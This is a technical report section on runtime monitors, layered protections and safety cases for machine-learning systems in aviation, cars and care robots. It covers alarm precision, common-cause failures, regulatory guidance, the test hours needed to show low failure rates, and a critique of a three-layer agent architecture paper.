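Even if a monitor's coverage stays the same, a better model changes what an alarm means. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that point to a real error is

*he* / (*he* + *f*(1 − *e*))

where *e* is the model's error rate, *h* is the share of errors that trigger an alarm, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that do. The table shows the result for 10,000 outputs and a monitor that catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct outputs.

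| Model's error rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 2 |

A more accurate model is safer because far fewer errors go undetected, but a smaller share of the monitor's alarms are correct. If the monitor catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct decisions, reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 1% lowers the share of correct alarms from 64% to about 14%. To keep that share at 64%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.45%. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% and the monitor caught only 60% of errors, 11% of alarms would be correct, and 40 errors per 10,000 decisions would go undetected instead of 20.

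Narrowing the operating envelope also increases the share of a monitor's alarms that are false if it removes conditions in which the model often fails. On the runway images, it removed few such conditions, and the share of the model monitor's rejections that were real errors stayed at just under 40%. The drone's person detector missed far fewer mannequins within its envelope, so an additional monitor there would probably produce a larger share of false alarms.

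Alarms can be useful even when few of them are correct. If 14% of alarms are correct, responding is worthwhile when a correct response prevents more than about six times the harm that a needless response causes. Slowing down slightly may meet this condition when an emergency stop does not.

People may respond less as false alarms accumulate, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. None of the experiments above included a person responding to alarms, so they do not measure the strength of this effect. Designers may have restricted the Airbus fuel warning to avoid false alarms, which would be indirect evidence that they take the effect seriously. A pilot also cannot respond to every image separately, because at 15 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means about 45 false alarms a minute.

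Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm reduces the number of alarms, but *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that a higher threshold chosen only to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. Suppose the model errs 1% of the time, and a new threshold cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of correct decisions but also cuts detection from 80% to 40% of errors. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 14% to 45%, so the alarm log looks better, but undetected errors triple. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore recommends that any change to the agent, the monitor or the backup be followed by a joint check of detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover.

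### What added knowledge leaves for a monitor

Knowledge augmentation should have similar effects on monitors, but this is an inference. The experiments described earlier measured the models' accuracy or how well they followed the rules, but not how a separate monitor's coverage changed when developers added the knowledge.

Suppose a detector gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. For 40 of those images, its output breaks a rule, for example by labelling a traffic light both red and green. The other 60 wrong outputs obey the rule. Engineers can use the rule in several ways.

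| Use of the rule | Wrong outputs | Rejected by a rule monitor | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Training that removes 36 of the 40 violations, then the monitor | 64 | 4 | 60 |
| Constraint layer that corrects half of the 40 properly, then the monitor | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Training with the rule reduces monitor coverage from 40% to about 6%, but safety is no worse and the system gains 36 correct outputs. However, a safety case that still assumed 40% coverage would wrongly predict 38 undetected errors instead of 60.

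The constraint layer gives the system 20 more correct outputs than the monitor alone, but also 20 more undetected errors, because it turns visible contradictions into mistakes that satisfy the rules. This is consistent with the measurements on ROAD-R, where the reliability-based correction eliminated every violation but hardly changed the detector's accuracy. A rule monitor placed after that correction would never raise an alarm. Engineers can avoid this by applying the monitor to the output before the layer changes it.

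Added knowledge can also increase coverage. If training with a new rule removed 30 of the 60 errors that the monitor can't detect, coverage would rise from 40% to 57%. It therefore makes sense to train with knowledge that addresses the errors the monitor misses, and to give the monitor different rules to check.

### One mistake in several protections

When protections share knowledge, one mistake in it can defeat them all, which is a more serious risk than lower coverage. If three protections each fail once in 100 uses, and fail independently, all three will fail together about once in a million uses. A common cause that occurs once in 10,000 uses makes joint failure about 100 times as frequent.

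Protections that share a rule can all fail together when that rule is wrong. Suppose engineers use the same braking rate, 7 m/s², to train a model that predicts stopping distances, to set the envelope's speed limit, and to decide when the safety filter brakes. With a one-second reaction time, a car at 30 m/s then needs 94 metres to stop, so all three protections permit that speed when visibility is 100 metres. On ice, where the car can brake at only about 2 m/s², it needs 255 metres, so all three are wrong even though they agree. Stolz and colleagues measured this kind of failure only for an outdated filter, and its effect on all three protections is an inference. Measuring the car's actual braking would provide evidence that does not depend on the shared rule.

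A shared dataset can have the same effect. Suppose the people who labelled the runway images marked some taxiways as runways. The detector learns to draw boxes around taxiways, and the model monitor treats the resulting activations as normal because those detections match the labels. The images look ordinary and the aircraft is within its approach cone, so the other monitors raise no alarm either. If the test images have the same labelling mistake, the wrong detections will be scored as correct. Images that other people collected and labelled could reveal the error. Separate data are only a partial remedy, because pairs of letter-recognition networks still had strongly correlated errors when they learned from different images.

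Protections that share a sensor may all receive the same wrong information. A camera knocked slightly out of alignment can still produce sharp images, and the detector can still find the runway in them correctly. Monitors that check the image or the network detect nothing unusual, but the system calculates the wrong position for the aircraft. Comparing that position with satellite positioning, which does not depend on the camera, could reveal the fault.

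A designer who writes both a program and its checks may overlook the same problem in both. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including computer games and managing an online service, and checks to warn if the programs stopped working. They then changed the environments so that many programs failed. For programs written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the checks missed 52% to 89% of the failures in four tasks but caught all eight in the fifth.

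In one game, a submarine had to rescue divers, and a program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. Cao and colleagues made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached one again, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm. An outside rule raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number, and it missed only 7% to 9% of the failures in three tasks. Another outside monitor, built from records of normal runs, caught most failures in the same tasks but also raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program still worked after the change.

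Such gaps are not inevitable when the same agent writes both the program and its checks. When the instructions explained that a failed check was the only way to call the agent back for repairs, new Codex programs missed 6% of failures in the submarine game instead of 69%, and 0% instead of 95% in a task that involved compiling reports. Three other models still missed at least 84% with the same explanation. Codex improved mainly because of what its checks measured, which suggests that a monitor should check whether the task is succeeding as well as whether each step works as expected.

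Using different sensors, data, methods and designers makes common-cause failures less likely, but it doesn't keep coverage constant. The monitor in the driving simulation had its own sensor and no learned parts, and its coverage still fell when the driver changed. Diversity can also add false alarms. For example, two independent monitors might watch a model that errs 1% of the time, each catching 80% of its errors and raising false alarms on 5% of its correct outputs. If either can raise the alarm, together they catch 96% of the errors, but only 9% of their alarms are correct. If both must agree, 72% of the alarms are correct, but they catch only 64% of the errors.

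## What a safety case can claim for the combined system

A safety case turns test results like these into an argument that an assessor can check. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three elements as claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim has to be definite enough to be true or false. Engineers can test "the monitor rejects at least 80% of the detector's errors inside the envelope", but "the monitor improves safety" is too vague.

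### A claim for each layer and a claim for the combination

A safety case for the runway detector might contain these claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses the detector only inside its envelope | Tests of the position limits, and a procedure for judging the weather | The position sensors are correct and someone checks for fog |
| Every accepted box has a possible size and shape for a runway | A proof that the software applies the rules | The rules fit every runway in the envelope |
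| Inside the envelope, the detector errs on at most a stated share of images | Tests on runways that were not in the training data | The test images represent real approaches and their labels are right |
| The monitors reject at least a stated share of these errors | Tests on the errors of this version of the detector | Errors in service resemble those in the tests |
| After an alarm, the pilot can break off the approach in time | Trials with pilots in a simulator | The pilot notices the alarm |
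| Together, these measures keep dangerous position errors below a stated rate per approach | Tests of the whole chain, and a search for common causes | The tests cover the ways in which several layers could fail at once |

The final claim needs its own evidence. In the runway experiment, 17.7% of the accepted results were still wrong with all three monitors running, even though each monitor could have met a modest target of its own. The detector's error rate is also per image, while the final claim is per approach, so engineers have to establish how many images the detector must get wrong to produce a dangerous position.

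The claim about one layer can depend on the claim about another. If engineers measured the monitors' coverage in clear daylight, the figure applies only if something keeps the detector from operating in fog, and the claim about the operating envelope has to establish that. Listing these assumptions exposes gaps like the missing weather check in the runway experiment.

Developers often write the safety case last. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find this habit widespread in the car industry. They warn that developers who start from existing evidence tend to fit the argument to it, and that this bias has already led to serious incidents, for instance in aviation. They recommend developing the argument and the system together from the start. If engineers write down early that the pilot must have time to react, they can still change the warning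 margin when a trial shows that it is too short.

### Meeting every criterion or backing each other up

A safety case can combine layers in two ways, which can lead to very different conclusions from the same test results. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a May 2026 position paper about agents controlled by language models, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot with three layers. One approves the robot's plans, one checks whether conditions are inside the envelope, and one prevents collisions. For illustration, they assume that the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%.

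They call the robot safe only if all three guarantees hold. Under this definition, adding a layer can never raise the probability of safety, because it adds another guarantee that could fail. Adding an independent barrier against the same hazard can raise it, because harm then occurs only if all the barriers fail. The next table applies both calculations to the same three probabilities.

| How the failures overlap | All three hold | All three fail |
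|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | 77% | 0% |
| They are independent | 78.7% | 0.04% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 90% | 5% |

If one fault causes several layers to fail on the same tasks, more tasks remain on which every layer works, but the layers are worse at backing each other up. Bensalem and colleagues say that ignoring this overlap makes their estimates too cautious. That is right for their definition of safety, but the same simplification would make an estimate for backup barriers too optimistic.

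Their layers mostly cannot back each other up anyway. Collision avoidance does not notice that the robot is entering a room it has no permission to enter. An emergency brake, on the other hand, can back up a car's planner, because both can prevent the same collision. To argue that it does so, engineers need evidence that:

- the brake covers the hazards that the planner may miss;
- it works often enough on the planner's actual failures, which may be harder than average;
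- it still has time to act after the planner has failed;
- no shared sensor, computer, dataset or assumption is likely to defeat both.

Multiplying average failure rates cannot replace the second item, except in special cases such as Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a channel that may be perfect.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European objectives come from EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. Level 1 covers AI that assists people, and Level 2 covers AI that decides or acts under their oversight. Torens and colleagues applied some of the objectives to the person detector on their drone. These concern the protections most directly:

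| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the envelope's parameters for the learned component and trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs fall within the specified ranges and distribution |
| EXP-06 and EXP-07 | Monitor whether outputs meet the specified limits on performance and confidence |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to respond |
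| SRM-01 and SRM-02 | Decide whether the remaining risk requires a further layer of protection, and provide one if it does |

EXP-05 covers both the envelope and unfamiliar inputs, so a position check alone would not satisfy it. For SRM-02, the guidance also expects applicants to include the added protections in the safety assessment and show that they are independent of each other, which is part of the evidence a backup argument needs.

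The guidance is not binding, but rules based on it are in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA plans to follow this with acceptable ways to comply and changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026) describes the proposal as the first of two stages.

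On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for ten weeks of comment. EASA says that it adds Level 3 (advanced automation), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which includes the kind of logical rules that developers combine with neural networks. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA still listed both documents as proposals. It also said that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A safety case that names the pilot as the fallback therefore has to show that the pilot can perform that role.

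A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is responsible for a separate aviation standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. In 2025, Torens and colleagues described it as forthcoming. Until the final text is available, applicants can use drafts to plan their evidence but cannot claim compliance.

### What road-vehicle rules ask for

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on building a structured safety argument for AI systems. Loba and colleagues point out that, under this guidance, the work continues for the system's entire life, which suits learned components that developers keep retraining. They also report that international regulation requires a safety argument before an automated vehicle can receive type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model.

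UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, the first UN rule for automated driving of this kind, took effect in 2021. It requires the car to detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and to ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The rule thus treats the operating limits, their monitor and the fallback as parts of one function.

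In the car industry, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk. Loba and colleagues object to safety cases that only collect the documents required by each standard, because meeting a list of requirements does not explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a system has a constant failure rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a failure-free test at 95% confidence, engineers set this probability to 0.05:

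e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the time needed to demonstrate a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour from 30 million to about 47 million hours. The test hours must also represent normal use, because 30 million hours on empty motorways would provide little evidence of safety on city streets.

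A fleet collects hours faster, but developers often change the model before it has collected enough. If 1,000 cars drive eight hours a day and receive a new model every 30 days, each version accumulates 240,000 hours. If no failures occur, those hours support a failure rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 125 times higher than 10⁻⁷. Adding the hours of all versions would be valid only if the newer versions were at least as safe as the older ones, which the test was supposed to establish.

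Some earlier evidence can remain valid after the model changes. Developers can run a new detector on old recordings and examine every image where its output differs. Old recordings work less well for testing a network that steers, because different steering leads to situations that the recordings do not contain. Tests of the brakes or the position sensors remain valid, but a monitor's measured coverage may not. The safety case should therefore state which changes make each piece of evidence invalid. This is harder when another company supplies the model because, as Lee and colleagues note, suppliers may update their models without notice.

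### Updating the estimate for each situation

An overall failure rate can also hide a higher rate in some conditions. Suppose a system runs for 30 million hours without a failure, 1% of them in fog, and the safety case claims at most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The 300,000 hours in fog support a limit of only 10⁻⁵ per hour for fog. If a new operator drives in fog 10% of the time, the evidence no longer excludes an overall rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the original claim.

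Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation. They divide the envelope by conditions such as weather and time of day, then count the component's successes *r* and failures *s* in each combination. In the simplest version, this gives

estimated success probability = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. Each new observation reduces the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector for people and other objects in images from cars.

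| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector performs much worse in fog at dawn or dusk than the overall estimate suggests. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting its use in these conditions or collecting more data. The existing data favour a restriction. If the 22 cases are independent, the true success rate is probably between about 10% and 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. But several of the people in these cases may have appeared in the same image, so the uncertainty could be larger.

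During operation, the system may be uncertain which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 80% to fog and 20% to clear weather, a missed person counts as 0.8 failures in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. Systematic errors in these probabilities do more harm than uncertainty. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-weather results to fog, even small amounts visibly raised the failure estimate for fog because there were so few real fog cases.

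The method also requires a way to check whether each output was right. The experiment used human labels, but a car on the road has no such labels, so someone must label recordings later or compare the output with another trustworthy source. The method cannot reveal a situation that nobody defined, and Herd and colleagues have so far tested it only on single components.

Old evidence can also hide a decline in performance, because the method gives every observation the same weight. Suppose a detector was right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, and a new version is right in only 900 of the next 1,000. The combined estimate is still about 98%, although the current rate is 90%. Developers should start a new count after retraining or give old results less weight.

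These estimates show where test hours are missing, and a system could use them to restrict itself in the situations with the weakest evidence. Millions of hours of testing are still necessary. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* takes a related approach for automated parking. A probabilistic model combines current measurements, such as light and fog, with uncertainty about the data and the network, and updates the system's level of confidence in its obstacle detector during the drive.

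### Contracts between the layers of a language-model agent

Another approach is to link the layers with contracts like those that Zheng and colleagues propose for perception, and to attach a probability to each guarantee. In the care-home example, a caregiver asks the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed, and leave resting residents alone. Bensalem and colleagues divide the work as follows:

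- The user layer checks the language model's plan against the request, the caregiver's permissions and the home's rules. It rejects a plan that takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer compares current conditions with the envelope. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

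The guarantee of each layer supplies the assumption of the next. Information also travels back up, so if moved furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports it and the user layer can produce a new plan. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both)

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 85.7%. Even in this favourable case, the robot would break a guarantee on about one task in seven.

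The formula is correct and does not require independence, but the paper's worked example contains an error. The three failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, so all guarantees hold on at least 77% of tasks. The paper then assumes that each pair of layers fails together on 2% of tasks, adds back 6 points, and presents 83% as a better lower bound. But adding back all 6 points counts a task as safe when all three layers fail. The paper puts such tasks at 0.4%, so the exact figure is 82.6%, and 83% is an upper bound.

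The two exact calculations for this system also disagree, with one giving 82.6% and the multiplication giving 85.7%. They differ because the example's conditional probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96 do not match its joint failure rates, which imply 0.916 and 0.949. An engineer who knows only the three separate failure rates can claim at most 77%.

Real values for the probabilities would be hard to obtain. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so the steps are not independent tests, and several layers may use the same language model and share its mistakes. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that developers must estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changes. They describe their formulas as a target for certification that is not yet ready for use.

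### Whether an agent needs exactly three layers

The paper's title calls three layers "structurally required" because the robot gets the information it needs at different times. It can check its permissions before it observes anything, but it needs its sensors to learn that Room 15 is closed, and it can detect a developing collision only while moving. The paper concludes that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave one kind of safety unchecked or implicitly contain the same three stages.

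Part of this argument is convincing. No amount of training would let a filter that only checks the plan predict that someone will step into the corridor ten seconds later. An agent in a changing environment therefore needs checks both before and while it acts.

The argument does not establish that there must be three layers. The paper counts a single program that performs all the checks at the right times as a hidden three-layer design, although such a program seems to be a counterexample. Apart from that, the claim concerns which checks must take place, and one, two or five components could perform them. Separate components may still be easier to test and audit, which is a good reason to prefer them.

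The division between the first two layers also depends on a requirement that the paper does not fully justify, which is that the robot approve the plan before observing the world. The paper's reason is that physical actions are often irreversible, but this supports approving the plan before acting, not before observing. A robot could stand still, look around, and then check its permissions and the envelope together. Some rules even require it to look first, since it may have to see whether a resident is resting. The bathroom camera is a fair counterexample because the observation itself does the harm, but it justifies an early check only on where the robot may look.

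Separating the other two layers has a similar weakness. The paper requires the envelope decision to be fixed before movement begins, so that the motion controller can rely on it. But conditions can change during the task, and the paper's own operational layer keeps checking them. One component could update the envelope decision and the motion limits together, as a car does when it lowers its speed limit after a sensor fault.

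Bensalem and colleagues report no experiment that compares designs with different numbers of layers. They cite a 2024 benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, though they accept that such results are consistent with their argument but do not prove it. The right number of layers may also depend on the agent. One that books flights may need a check on each payment instead of the collision avoidance a robot needs.
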